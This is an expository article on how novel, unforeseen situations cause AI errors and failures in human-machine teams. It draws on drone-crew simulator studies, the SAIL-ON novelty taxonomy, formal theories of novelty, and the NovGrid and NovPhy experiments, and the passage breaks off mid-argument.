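# Novel situations and unexpected events as a cause of failure in human-machine teams

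## Open worlds, unexpected events and human-machine teams

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one AI system that share a task, have different roles and depend on each other's work. Researchers study such teams in defence, health care and industry. Designers build the AI system with certain situations in mind, and its training data covers only some situations, but in use the team encounters others. The AI system may then make errors, and because people depend on its work, those errors can cause the whole team to fail.

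Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, for example, had crews of three photograph ground targets with a simulated reconnaissance drone. A navigator planned the route, a photographer worked the camera, and a pilot flew the aircraft. The researchers had told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was a computer program, and everyone communicated by text chat. The first mission ran without faults. In a later mission, the pilot kept asking for information it needed after the navigator and photographer had sent it. In another, the pilot applied the wrong airspeed and altitude for the target. Each fault lasted seven minutes of a 40-minute mission, and the only remedy was to keep sending accurate information until it took effect.

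The crew's AI pilot was actually an experimenter in another room following a script. This method, called Wizard of Oz, lets researchers stage a machine failure at a moment they choose. Experimenters call an event they inject this way a perturbation, and some call it a roadblock. One common reason a real AI pilot would start to fail is that it has met something its designers did not prepare it for.

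### Closed and open worlds

AI designers usually begin by closing the world, which means they fix a task, for example a set list of diseases and symptoms, and optimise a system to solve it. Dietterich (2024) illustrates this in *AI in Open Worlds* with software for checking the health of streams. The mix of insect species in a stream indicates which pollutants have been in the water, so researchers planned to photograph netted specimens and have a program count the species. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or other biological groupings), and the researchers trained an image classifier on them.

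During training, a program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels that people have attached to the examples. The trained classifier then chooses among 54 answers. Many classifiers also give each answer a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1, so the full probability is divided among the 54 groups even when an insect belongs to none of them. This reflects the closed-world assumption that everything the classifier encounters will be on its list. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects and the world about 76,000, and a net also brings up leaves and trash.

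Other kinds of AI and engineering share the assumption. A planning program can only pursue goals that its fixed vocabulary can express. Safety engineers who list the known hazards and leave a margin around each also assume a closed world, because a hazard missing from the list gets no margin.

Training data add a statistical assumption. The training distribution is the pattern of cases behind the data: which inputs occur, how often, and with which correct answers. If x stands for an input (here a photograph) and y for its correct label, machine learning ordinarily assumes that

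P_train(x, y) = P_use(x, y)

When this equality holds, accuracy on examples that the developers kept back from training is a fair guide to accuracy in use. Distribution shift is any departure from it. The insect collection had equal numbers from each of its 54 groups, which a real stream is unlikely to have. That shift is mild if the stream contains only those groups, because the classifier still has a right answer available for every insect. It has no right answer available for a leaf. Researchers call cases like this novelty, meaning that they violate an assumption in the system's model of its world.

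Dietterich pictures this as a set of regions, of which the task is the smallest. The modelled universe is everything that the system's categories and features can represent, the known universe is everything the designer knows about, and the possible universe is presumably without limit. In a narrow system such as the insect classifier, the modelled universe is no larger than the task. Its designers knew that streams contain leaves, but the model could not represent them. A Onewheel, a powered board with a single wheel, is a harder case, because an engineer listing road users before its invention could not have included it.

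Developers train foundation models, including the large language models behind current chat assistants, on very broad collections of data. In Dietterich's view, their modelled universe is therefore nearly identical to the known universe, although the knowledge they have learned may be unreliable. Some things still lie outside both universes, unanticipated by the designers and absent from the training data. An open world is a setting in which such things can occur.

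*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) adds that the change must come suddenly and without announcement, and that the system must cope by itself with little experience of the new conditions. This excludes a car maker that gathers data from its fleet, retrains the driving software and ships a new version, because there the developers do the adapting. The definition fits a team in the middle of a mission, such as the drone crew, which has seven minutes and can't wait for developers to ship a repair.

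### Tools, supervised machines and teammates

Only some of the ways people work with machines count as teamwork. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, bases its criteria for a team on research on human teams, whose members share a goal, hold assigned roles and depend on one another to carry them out. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the committee does not count these as team members because they have no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding of the task.

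An operator who supervises automation is closer to the boundary. In supervisory control, the person sets the goals, monitors the process, and steps in when it is not running normally. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares an autopilot with a drone that replaces a fighter pilot's wingman. The pilot sets a heading on the autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, and can easily check what it does. With the drone, the pilot has to give up some control, trusting it to help when needed, and the two have to communicate well enough to deal with a changing task.

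The categories overlap in practice. The committee itself counts a person supervising an AI aide among the ways to team people with AI, and it reports general agreement that a human should be in charge. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference as one of degree, ranging from low collaboration in plain human-machine interaction to high collaboration in teaming.

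The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the team metaphor. He worries that designers cannot build machines that live up to the word "teammate" and that users will be misled. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves human goals. The committee conceded that the AI systems of the time fell substantially short of being effective teammates. It kept the metaphor as a standard to build towards, noted that military units have long worked with animals, and denied that the word implies equal authority or ability. Shneiderman's worry is a good reason for makers to describe their products carefully. The choice of word matters less for analysing failures, because people are exposed to a machine's errors when they depend on its work.

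The members of the drone crew depend on one another. The navigator tells the pilot which target comes next and what limits apply to the flight there. The pilot and photographer then agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera's zoom and shutter speed and stay within those limits. When the target is in range, the photographer takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good, and the crew either moves on or tries again. A pilot that flies at the wrong altitude can spoil the photograph and delay the rest of the route, even if the navigator and photographer have done their jobs correctly.

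### What team members need to know about each other

People manage this kind of dependence by anticipating one another. A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system is for, how it works and what it will do next. Team members share a mental model to the degree that their ideas agree. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes shared mental models as covering the equipment, the task, how the team works together, and the teammates themselves, including their knowledge, skills and preferences. A navigator with a good model of the photographer's job can send information before the photographer asks for it.

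It is uncertain how far the idea of shared mental models applies to machines. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, finds it unclear how such models differ when some members are AI systems, under what conditions they form, and how researchers should measure them. An AI system may contain no representation of its human colleagues. In that case, the most a team can have is accurate human expectations of the machine, and novel situations put that accuracy at risk. The crew bases its expectations of the AI pilot on how it behaves in training and on ordinary missions. Those expectations may be wrong in other conditions, and the crew won't find out until the pilot does something odd.

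Mental models are fairly stable, whereas situation awareness changes from minute to minute. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines it at three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. The National Academies cite her definition of team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. If the navigator has noticed that the drone is flying too high but the photographer, who must adjust the camera, has not, then team situation awareness is poor even though one member has the information. Endsley uses a separate term, shared situation awareness, for the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things they need to know in common.

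Some drone-crew researchers measure team situation awareness by whether the team acts on a perturbation and overcomes it. This is easier to score than what people understand, but it is not quite the same thing. A crew may understand exactly what has gone wrong but run out of time to fix it, and would then be scored as lacking awareness.

Engineers who design human-machine teams around their interdependencies commonly require the machine to be observable, predictable and directable. A machine is observable if its teammates can see its status, its intentions and the information it has. It is predictable if they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan their own. It is directable if they can change what it does, and in a full team it can direct them as well.

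The faulty drone pilot meets none of these requirements. When it repeats a request, the crew cannot tell whether the message was lost or the pilot failed to interpret it. Nobody knows how many repetitions it will take, and the chat messages the crew uses to steer the pilot have stopped working. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* lists similar requirements for combat aircraft, including common ground and coordinated adaptation, and argues that capability alone does not make a machine a teammate. A machine may also meet every requirement in familiar conditions but fail to meet them in unfamiliar ones, so a check under normal conditions is weak evidence of how it will perform in others.

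### Two research traditions

AI researchers and team researchers came to these problems separately. Eric Horvitz's 2008 presidential address to the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, was about AI in the open world. According to Dietterich, Horvitz stressed the complexity of the world and the need to combine sensing, learning and reasoning. In his own presidential address in 2016, Dietterich put more weight on what designers have not foreseen, such as unknown failure modes and new categories of object or behaviour.

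The US defence research agency DARPA then funded a large programme on the subject, SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder and colleagues, one of whom gives DARPA as his affiliation, describe its three aims as finding principles for characterising novelty, building systems that act well in open worlds, and demonstrating them in several domains. Ten teams designed agents and six designed evaluations, with a firewall between the two groups. A 2022 AAAI symposium on designing AI for open worlds included 22 papers.

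The other tradition is older. Researchers have studied military teams in the field since the 1950s and 1960s, and by 1995 some were writing about AI as a teammate for human operators. The synthetic-teammate project, described in 2010, set out to replace the pilot in a drone's ground crew with software. The experimenter plays the same role in Johnson and colleagues' simulator. The National Academies produced their 2022 report for a part of the Air Force Research Laboratory that works on human performance. According to the report, AI developers who do not know the research on teams too often presume to know what good human-AI teaming is.

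### From novelty to outcome

The two traditions meet in a chain of events in which something novel happens, the AI system makes an error, the error affects what the people on the team know or do, and the team does the task less well. Lyons and colleagues suggest that teams of people and autonomous machines may be most necessary in open-ended missions, where nobody can specify everything in advance. In such missions, the machine is also more likely to encounter something outside its training distribution.

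A change in the world does not always lead to failure. The system may perform as well as before because its method does not depend on what changed, or a person may catch the error before it does harm. Problems can also start later in the chain. In the drone simulator, the photographer's screen sometimes lost its flight data while the pilot was working normally, and the crew had to share the missing figures by chat.

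The effect of an unexpected event on the team depends on how its members have divided the work. If the machine detects that it can't handle a case, it may pass the decision to a person who has too little time or information to take over. If it doesn't detect this, it may give wrong advice that looks like its usual advice, and the person may rely on it. In a crew with tightly linked roles, one late or mistaken action disrupts the timing of everyone else's. People may also notice that the machine's assessment contradicts their own, which creates a conflict over which one the team should follow.

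*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a scoping review, attributes systematic failures in remote ship operations to synthetic agents' lack of flexibility in novel or ambiguous situations. However, a scoping review maps the existing literature and does not itself test a cause. Experiments tend to cover only part of the path from novel events to team failure. SAIL-ON scored AI agents against other AI agents when something novel occurred, but did not measure the effect on a human team. Johnson and colleagues did study teams, but the pilot's errors were scripted and not caused by novelty.

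## What makes a situation novel

The definition of novelty as a violated assumption comes from the SAIL-ON programme. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) explains that these assumptions may be implicit or explicit, and may concern the physical environment or other agents and their interactions. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts, so the definition can cover people as well as programs.

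Some assumptions are explicit. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a program that encounters a missile with a range of 51 km when its world model sets the maximum at 50 km. Other assumptions are implicit, and designers may not know they have made them. Doctor and colleagues describe planning software for an underwater robot. Its developers had worked in a simulator, where sensor readings changed only when something had really changed. At sea, noise makes the readings vary constantly. Software that still treats every variation as a real change reports one discrepancy after another and may replan endlessly, while the robot freezes or drifts off course and loses contact with its operators. The developers got the robot working by grouping the readings into ranges, so that small variations no longer counted as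 changes.

Whether a situation is novel depends on the assumptions of the agent facing it. If the designers had allowed for ranges of 40 to 60 km, the 51 km missile would not be novel to their program. The same is true of people. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of self-checkout machines, which were new to supermarket customers in the early 2000s and are now familiar to most of them.

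### The world, the observation and the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), put the idea into mathematical form. The world is in some state w, to which the agent has no direct access. Sensors, and any processing outside the agent, turn w into an observation x:

x = P(w)

P is the perceptual operator. For the insect classifier, w is the specimen in the net and x is the photograph. The agent combines x with its current internal state to produce a new internal state and an action, which for a classifier is the answer it reports.

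Whether a state is new depends on what it is compared with. The framework uses a record, E, of every world state the agent has experienced, whether or not the agent remembers them. It also uses a dissimilarity measure, D, which takes two states and gives zero if they are the same for the purposes of the task and a larger number the more they differ. A state w′ is a world novelty if even the most similar state in the record differs from it by more than a threshold, δ:

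min D_world(w, w′) > δ_world, over all w in E

It is an observation novelty if the same is true of what the sensors deliver:

min D_obs(w, w′) > δ_obs, over all w in E

Agent novelty depends on how the agent processes an input x. It occurs when the agent cannot match x to any of its internal states, or assigns x to a special state for new inputs. If the agent confidently matches x to the wrong state, agent novelty does not occur.

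A situation can be novel in one of these senses but not another. A leaf in the net is new in the world and looks new in the photograph, but a classifier with 54 possible answers will still label it as an insect. Boult and colleagues call this ignored novelty. If the classifier answered "unknown" instead, the novelty would be unanimous. A new species that looks exactly like a familiar one in photographs would be an imperceptible novelty. In faux novelty, the observation or the agent's reaction is new but the world is not, for example when a transmission error garbles the picture of a familiar scene.

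These differences affect who on a team can notice the problem. A person looking at the classifier's photographs can spot the leaf, but someone has to examine the specimen itself to discover the look-alike species.

Only an observer who knew the true state of the world and had the full record could establish that something is a world novelty. A working agent has to approximate the dissimilarity measure from data or from rules its designers wrote. The measure and the thresholds also depend on the task and on what users need, so there are infinitely many possible theories of novelty for any one task. Two research groups can therefore disagree about whether an event was novel without either making a mistake.

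### Novelty that does not affect the task

A change can exceed the threshold and still do no harm. Boult and colleagues measure harm by regret, which is the loss from the agent's action a minus the loss from the best available action a*:

R(x, a) = loss(x, a) − loss(x, a*)

The researchers tested this on CartPole, a simulation in which a program keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The loss is 1 if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart goes too far from the centre, and 0 otherwise. The program observes the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. It has to assume values for everything else, including gravity, the length of the pole and the strength of its push. They changed some of these hidden values and did not let the program adapt.

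Reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push strength did not affect how well the program balanced the pole, even though it was using the wrong values to predict the pole's movements. But when a constant sideways force acted on the cart, the program did worse the further that force was from the value it assumed. This is probably because a sideways force changes which push is correct, whereas under stronger gravity the program should still push the cart towards the side on which the pole is falling.

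The change in push strength increased the error in the program's predictions but did not hurt its performance. A system that treated prediction error as a sign of danger would have raised a false alarm.

Boult and colleagues call a world novelty with minimal regret a "managed novelty". They call it a "nuisance novelty" when regret calculated from the true state of the world differs significantly from regret calculated from what the agent could observe. An invisible pendulum that sometimes hits the pole could cause this, because the program might choose the best push given what it could see and still fail. Chadwick and colleagues use "nuisance novelty" more loosely, for changes that probably make no difference, such as the extra kilometre of missile range. Boult and colleagues' framework would class that change as a managed novelty.

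Designers can also choose a dissimilarity measure that ignores changes irrelevant to the task, as *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) describes. Repainting the cart would then not count as novelty. However, it is difficult to know in advance which changes are irrelevant. Boult and colleagues warn that new states may affect a task in unpredictable ways, and regret can only be calculated afterwards.

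### Changes to the environment

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, begins with novelty that comes from the environment. In his example, an unmanned underwater vehicle designed for coastal water near the surface enters a region with different physical characteristics. Unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, strong currents can drag it off course, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent can degrade its batteries.

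Langley describes an environment by its layout in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change those structures, and the constraints on what can happen. Novelty is a change to any of these. For example, kelp can be a new structure, a battery reaction can be a new process, and a reversed current changes the spatial layout. A new rule in a race would change the constraints.

In Langley's definition of open-world learning, an agent with little experience of sudden, unannounced changes must find out when they occurred and how to revise its expertise to restore acceptable performance. He assumes that the changes are reasonably stable, because otherwise the agent would have nothing lasting to learn. For example, a drone that has entered a windier region needs a better model of the wind, whereas a single gust requires only a brief correction.

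Some examples are harder to classify. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) describes a large predatory bird attacking a drone from above over the Amazon rainforest. The attack may be over in seconds, but the drone's model has a lasting gap if it does not include birds that attack.

In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) define novelty as the difference between two environments, without reference to any agent. They do so because, if novelty depended on experience, two agents with different histories would never face the same novelty, and evaluators could not compare how well they handle it. Boult and colleagues had already objected to theories, such as Langley's, that generate novelties from a set of possible transformations. They argue that any such set is itself a closed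 world, so the theory must be incomplete.

Both objections are reasonable, but they apply to different purposes. An evaluator comparing agents needs a change that others can describe and repeat. An investigator explaining why a team failed needs to know what that machine and those people expected. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes software for testing agents, uses "transformation" for a change to the environment, which may introduce a novelty for some agents, depending on their knowledge, perception and representations. With this distinction, an investigator can ask separately what changed and for whom it was new.

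### The eight SAIL-ON types

SAIL-ON's researchers also sorted novelties by the part of the world that changes. An early list from 2019 had nine types, and the final one has eight. Holder and colleagues illustrate each of the eight with a change to chess. A drone crew with a real AI pilot could also meet all eight, and the table adds an invented example of each from the pilot's point of view.

| Type | What is new | Chess | Drone crew |
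|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A thing without goals | The board has more columns | A tethered balloon floats beside the next target |
| Agents | Someone or something with goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | A second drone with its own crew enters the area |
| Actions | The behaviour of another agent | The opponent takes more time per move | The photographer starts asking for three passes over each target |
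| Relations | A fixed relationship between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | Two targets lie closer together than on any earlier mission |
| Interactions | The way behaviour affects several entities | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece | Climbing now interrupts the photographer's video link |
| Environment | A condition independent of any one entity | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | A strong wind blows across the whole area |
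| Goals | What another agent is trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | The navigator puts saving fuel ahead of photographing every target |
| Events | A series of changes that do not all result directly from an agent's choices | Captured pieces return after a delay | The engine overheats when the drone flies fast in hot weather |

The pilot's teammates, the navigator and photographer, are part of the world outside it, so they can be a source of novelty, as in the rows for actions and goals.

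According to Molineaux and colleagues, the types have no required order, and SAIL-ON's researchers called the list a hierarchy for historical reasons. The programme meant the types to be mutually exclusive, but the wording was so ambiguous that the groups generating novelties followed different standards. Molineaux and colleagues therefore wrote a formal test for each type. Under their test, an event must have at least one trigger outside any agent's control and at least one that an agent's action directly affects. The overheating engine passes because it depends on both the weather and the pilot's choice of speed. Wind belongs under environment because the pilot's actions don't affect it.

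Even with formal tests, the type of novelty can depend on how someone represents the environment. A program that has learned its own representation may therefore classify a change differently from a person watching the same change. If the program reports the type to its teammates, they may misunderstand the report even when it is correct under the program's representation.

Chadwick and colleagues applied the types to Scenario Zero, a simulated mission in which an AI agent controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an enemy ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers. The scenario has no human teammate, so they applied the types only to what might change around the agent.

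An embassy near the target, where the jet must not fire, is an object novelty. Longer missile range is an agent novelty, because the researchers treat the launchers as agents with goals. A launcher that becomes mobile, or turns into a decoy, is an action novelty. A launcher that stops defending the store and sets out to destroy the jet is a goal novelty. The sixth type in their version, "rules", covers constraints that affect every entity, such as a delay before anyone can carry out an order to fire.

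Chadwick and colleagues class a sensor that stops sending data as a relation novelty and one that sends false data as an interaction novelty. This distinction would matter to a human-machine team, since people can usually see that a sensor has stopped, whereas false readings may look normal. Other placements are debatable. For example, the researchers class an enemy fighter jet that appears midway through the mission as an event, but somebody presumably sent it, so it seems to fit better under agents. They accept that some novelties could fit more than one type, and they chose the best fit for each.

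### Drift, rare events, anomalies, new classes and attacks

Gamage and colleagues note that researchers sometimes call novel situations anomalies or out-of-distribution data. The terms overlap, but a team may need to respond differently to what each describes.

Drift is a slow change in the statistics of what a system encounters. For example, the mix of insects in a stream might shift over ten years while the species stay the same. Boult and colleagues allow a change in frequencies to count as a world novelty, but their formula can miss a slow one. The record of experience grows to include each recent year, so this year's stream is always close to last year's and may never cross the threshold. A classifier trained only once, ten years ago, could by then be badly out of date. The drift violates the classifier's assumptions about frequencies, but it falls outside open-world AI as Holder and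 colleagues define it, because the change is gradual and the developers have time to retrain the system.

A rare event is not novel if the agent is prepared for it. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) defines novelty as a change that an agent cannot understand from either its knowledge base or its past experience. A drone with a programmed procedure for engine failure has the relevant knowledge even if its engine has never failed. Boult and colleagues compare new states only with past experience, so their definition could count the first engine failure as novel.

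A situation is novel to an agent that isn't prepared for it, even if the designer knew it could happen. Developers of self-driving cars know that traffic accidents happen, but Gamage and colleagues describe them as generally novel to the cars, because accidents are rare in the training data and usually look different each time.

An anomaly is an observation that does not match expectations, and novelty is only one possible explanation for it. If an underwater vehicle veers to the right, the cause may be a cross current it has no model of, a misaligned propeller or a passing sensor error. Langley's design uses one component to look for anomalies and another to form and compare hypotheses about their causes.

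One kind of novelty is an unseen class, which is a category missing from the training data, such as a new disease in medical images. Most of the chess examples instead involve familiar pieces that start, move or score differently.

Adversarial inputs are designed to make a system fail. The term describes their purpose, so they may or may not be novel. Holder and colleagues mention attacks on Go programs in which opponents use a strategy the programs have little experience of. If developers later prepare a program for that strategy, the strategy is still adversarial but no longer novel.

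### Hard cases

Suppose developers train a vision model to recognise vehicles in summer photographs, and it is then used in snow. The developers know about snow, but it may still violate the model's assumptions. For example, the model may have learned to rely on the dark road surface around a car, which snow hides. This is less serious than the leaf in the stream, because the correct answer is still among those the model can give. A model that relies on the car's shape may do as well as before, which would make the snow a managed novelty. The developers may not know which features their model uses until they test it in snow.

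Familiar faults can also occur in an unfamiliar combination. Suppose two faults from the drone simulator happened at once: the photographer's screen lost its flight data, and the pilot kept repeating requests. The photographer would depend on the chat while the pilot was failing to process messages. A check that compared each fault separately with past experience would find nothing new. The combination is novel because the remedy for each fault assumes that the other part of the team is working. Most new combinations are harmless, however, and an agent that treated every one as novel would raise alarms constantly.

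A teammate who changes strategy may violate the machine's assumptions about how people behave. When the photographer starts asking for three passes over each target, a pilot program that expects one request may treat the others as mistakes. The photographer may have found a better way of working, been given a new goal or noticed a fault in the camera, but the program cannot tell which from the requests alone. An explanation in advance would help if the program can use it. SAIL-ON's guidance allowed evaluators to count a goal change as novelty even when a teammate communicated it. Under the working definition, though, a new order is not novel to a program built to accept new orders, because it violates none of the program's assumptions. People can have the same problem with the machine, since a program that adapts to a novelty changes its own behaviour and may surprise its crew.

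The case for a mixed team depends on events that are new to the machine but routine for a person. Suppose the next target is in a valley that fills with fog every morning. The AI pilot has no experience of fog, but the navigator has worked in the area for years and knows the fog clears by ten. The navigator moves the target to later in the route, and the crew loses little time. Military personnel may have a lot of this kind of knowledge because, as Chadwick and colleagues point out, they train extensively on "what if" scenarios.

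This advantage disappears when the people are also unprepared. During NATO's 1999 bombing campaign in the Kosovo War, Serbian forces were better equipped than expected. Their air defences made NATO aircraft fly higher, where targets were harder to locate, and the allied forces had to find solutions during the operation. An AI system with the same gaps in its knowledge would not have helped them, and they would not have had the experience to correct it.

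Even a person with the right knowledge has to realise in time that the machine needs it. A pilot program that registers the fog as new can request help from the navigator. If it does not, the navigator has to notice the fog without its help. That may be impossible if the navigator sees the valley only on a map the program produces, because a program that does not represent fog will not draw it.

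## How novelty degrades an AI system's performance

An AI pilot that cannot represent fog still produces its usual map and flight plan when fog fills a valley. The kind of mistake a system makes depends on how it turns observations into output. A classifier picks a label from a list, a planner calculates actions from a model of the world, and a learned policy repeats the actions that earned reward in training.

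### A classifier must choose a known class

The insect classifier first turns a photograph into one score for each group it knows. A high score means that the photograph has many of the features that went with that group in training. The classifier then converts the scores into probabilities, usually with a formula called softmax. If it knows only three groups, with scores s_1, s_2 and s_3, the probability of the first group is

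p_1 = e^(s_1) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3))

where e is about 2.718. For scores of 4, 1 and 0, the three terms are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The first group therefore gets 54.6 / 58.3, or about 94%, and the other two share the remaining 6%.

If the photograph instead shows a leaf whose outline resembles the first group of insects, the classifier may still report that group at 94%, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The formula also discards useful information, because only the differences between the scores affect the result. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94%, even though they may mean that the photograph matches all three groups badly.

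The developers adjusted the classifier on photographs of insects, and nothing in that process determined how it would score anything else, such as a leaf. A leaf would get 33% for each of the three groups if it resembled them equally, and a person who saw those scores would know to check the photograph, but the scores may be uneven.

### A planner relies on rules that no longer hold

A planner uses a model of how the world responds to actions to search for an action that leads to the goal. If the world changes so that the model is no longer accurate, the planner may still find an action, but that action may no longer work.

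In the puzzle game Angry Birds, for example, the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. In textbook physics, a bird that leaves the slingshot at speed v and angle θ will, after travelling a horizontal distance x, be at height

y = x tan θ − g x² / (2 v² cos² θ)

where g is the strength of gravity. A planner can use this to look for an angle at which y equals the height of the pig. Suppose the pig is 20 metres away and 10 metres up, the launch speed is 20 metres per second, and g is 10. An angle of 45 degrees works, because the bird would reach a height of 20 metres without gravity and gravity lowers it by 10.

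If gravity now pulls upwards, the minus sign in the formula should be a plus. The planner still uses the minus sign and returns 45 degrees, so the bird passes 30 metres above the pig. Checking the calculation will not help, because the arithmetic is correct. If the program registers only that the bird flew too high, it cannot determine whether gravity, the slingshot or the wind has changed.

### A learned policy follows cues that no longer predict reward

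A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its policy by trying actions and making those that led to reward more likely. The program can choose actions based on a cue that regularly came before the reward, such as the colour of a key, without representing why those actions work.

Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, tested what happens when a learned cue stops working. Their program moved around a six-by-six grid containing two keys and a locked door. They trained it for 500,000 steps while one key opened the door, then made the other key open it instead, without announcing the change.

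After the change, the program's reward fell to 0.05, on a scale where a program acting at random scored 0. It rose to 0.22 after one more episode. After about 300,000 further steps it leveled off at 0.8, which was lower than before the change.

The task had hardly changed, since the program still had to fetch a key, open the door and walk to the goal. A person who understood how keys work would probably have tried the other key after the first failed. The program could recover only by continuing its ordinary training, a baseline Balloch and colleagues chose so that others could compare better methods with it. They report results for only one change and one kind of learning program, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not show how large such losses usually are.

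Novelty can also make a task easier without the AI system benefiting. If a door no longer needs a key, a policy that has stopped exploring may still fetch one every time. It reaches the goal as often as before, so its success rate does not show the wasted effort.

### Visible failure and confident failure

Some failures are easy to see. The underwater robot that replanned endlessly either froze or drifted off course. Other systems stop with an error message or report a low probability. A confident failure is harder to see because the output looks the same as when the system is right. The classifier reports an insect at 94%, the planner gives an exact angle, and the policy goes straight to the old key.

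How long a confident failure stays hidden depends on the task. When a bird flies over a pig, the error is obvious within seconds. If the classifier counts a leaf as an insect, the totals for the stream will be slightly wrong, and no one may ever notice. The person reading the results cannot use the 94% as a warning, because the classifier reports similar figures for clear photographs of real insects. Confident errors are therefore especially likely to mislead the people on a team.

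### People and programs in altered physics puzzles

NovPhy measures how novelty affects performance on physics puzzles in a research version of Angry Birds. Gamage and colleagues designed one novelty for each of the eight SAIL-ON types and combined each with five kinds of puzzle. The player has to hit a target with a single force or with several, or make an object roll, fall or slide onto it. For each of the 40 combinations, they also made a matching puzzle without the novelty.

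By design, players in NovPhy could not solve an altered puzzle while avoiding the novelty, and the solution had to differ from that of the normal puzzle. NovPhy therefore measures how well players cope with changes that affect the task, but not how often a change in the real world would affect a task.

The researchers tested 47 people aged 20 to 35, none of them experienced players. Each person played ten sequences of one to four normal levels followed by four altered ones. The 11 programs played 40 sequences for each combination, with up to 40 normal levels followed by 40 altered ones. Three of the programs followed hand-written rules and had competed in an annual Angry Birds contest for AI. Seven could learn or search for new solutions, and one fired at random.

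The table compares people with four of the programs. Three of these use a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate how much reward each possible shot will bring. One DQN stayed fixed after training, one kept learning, and one had an added component for adapting to novelty. The fourth program, Datalab, chooses among six hand-written strategies. Each figure is the percentage of altered levels passed towards the end of a sequence, averaged over the five kinds of puzzle.

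| Novelty | People | Fixed DQN | DQN that continued to learn | DQN built to adapt | Datalab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: a pig or block has a new colour | 95 | 65 | 66 | 79 | 37 |
| Agents: a fan blows objects to the right | 85 | 6 | 21 | 73 | 5 |
| Actions: an upward air current gets stronger | 78 | 7 | 13 | 56 | 3 |
| Interactions: round wooden objects become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 24 | 75 | 10 |
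| Relations: the slingshot is on the right side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Environment: gravity pulls upwards | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goals: the air current pushes down | 78 | 7 | 9 | 45 | 8 |
| Events: a storm follows the first bird | 76 | 27 | 21 | 21 | 13 |

Averaged over the eight novelties, people passed about 84% of the levels and the fixed DQN about 15%. People also had much less practice, since their figures come from the last two of four altered levels and the programs' figures come from the last 20 of 40. With magnetic objects, the adapting DQN eventually did better than people, but it had not matched them within the first four levels.

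The programs scored low for different reasons. Gamage and colleagues had supplied a tool that calculates trajectories under the game's normal conditions. They attribute the adapting programs' failures under inverted gravity, and with the slingshot on the right, to this tool, which the programs could not adjust. The program that fired at random did not depend on the tool's calculations, which were wrong under inverted gravity. It passed 3% of levels in that condition, which is still very poor but slightly more than any other program.

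Failure to notice the change explains only part of the gap, because a program can be alerted to a novelty and still respond poorly. People correctly reported a novelty in 96% of sequences, usually in the first altered level. Datalab, the best program at this overall, did so in 27% to 65%, depending on the novelty. But the researchers signaled the start of the novelty to the seven learning programs, which still did worse than people in most conditions.

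The scores also do not directly measure how much novelty reduced performance, because some programs were weak from the start. Pig Shooter, a rule-based program that fires only at pigs, passed just 2% of levels even when the novelty was a new colour, so its poor results with the fan or the storm are weak evidence of novelty's effect. The fixed DQN's results are more informative, since it passed 65% of levels with a new colour but only 6% with a fan.

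### Why some novelty does no harm

A new colour was the least harmful novelty for most of the programs because they could usually keep playing as before. A change does no harm if the system still chooses the same action and that action still works, as with stronger gravity in the pole-balancing test. When gravity is inverted, the planner still chooses the same angle, but that angle no longer works. A program that recognises pigs by their colour might choose a different target after a colour change, even though the physics is the same.

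Training can keep a system from relying on a particular detail of its environment. Balloch and colleagues give the example of moving the goal to another part of a grid. A program trained with the goal always in one corner may keep going to that corner, while one trained on many random layouts may perform almost as well as before.

People sometimes coped with a novelty in NovPhy without noticing it. When the air current became stronger in puzzles that needed only a single force, they had to adjust their aim slightly, and they did equally well whether or not they had noticed the change. Players who correct each shot based on where the last one landed can handle a small change in the current, whatever they think caused the miss.

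### The argument from broad training

NovGrid and NovPhy predate 2025, and their learning programs trained only on small games. Newer systems are often agents that use a large language model to choose actions and operate other software. Since their training covers an enormous range of subjects, one could argue that novelty will soon stop being a serious problem. The argument has three premises:

- A situation is novel only relative to what a system has trained on.
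- Training now covers most of what deployment brings.
- A capable system can work out the rest on the spot.

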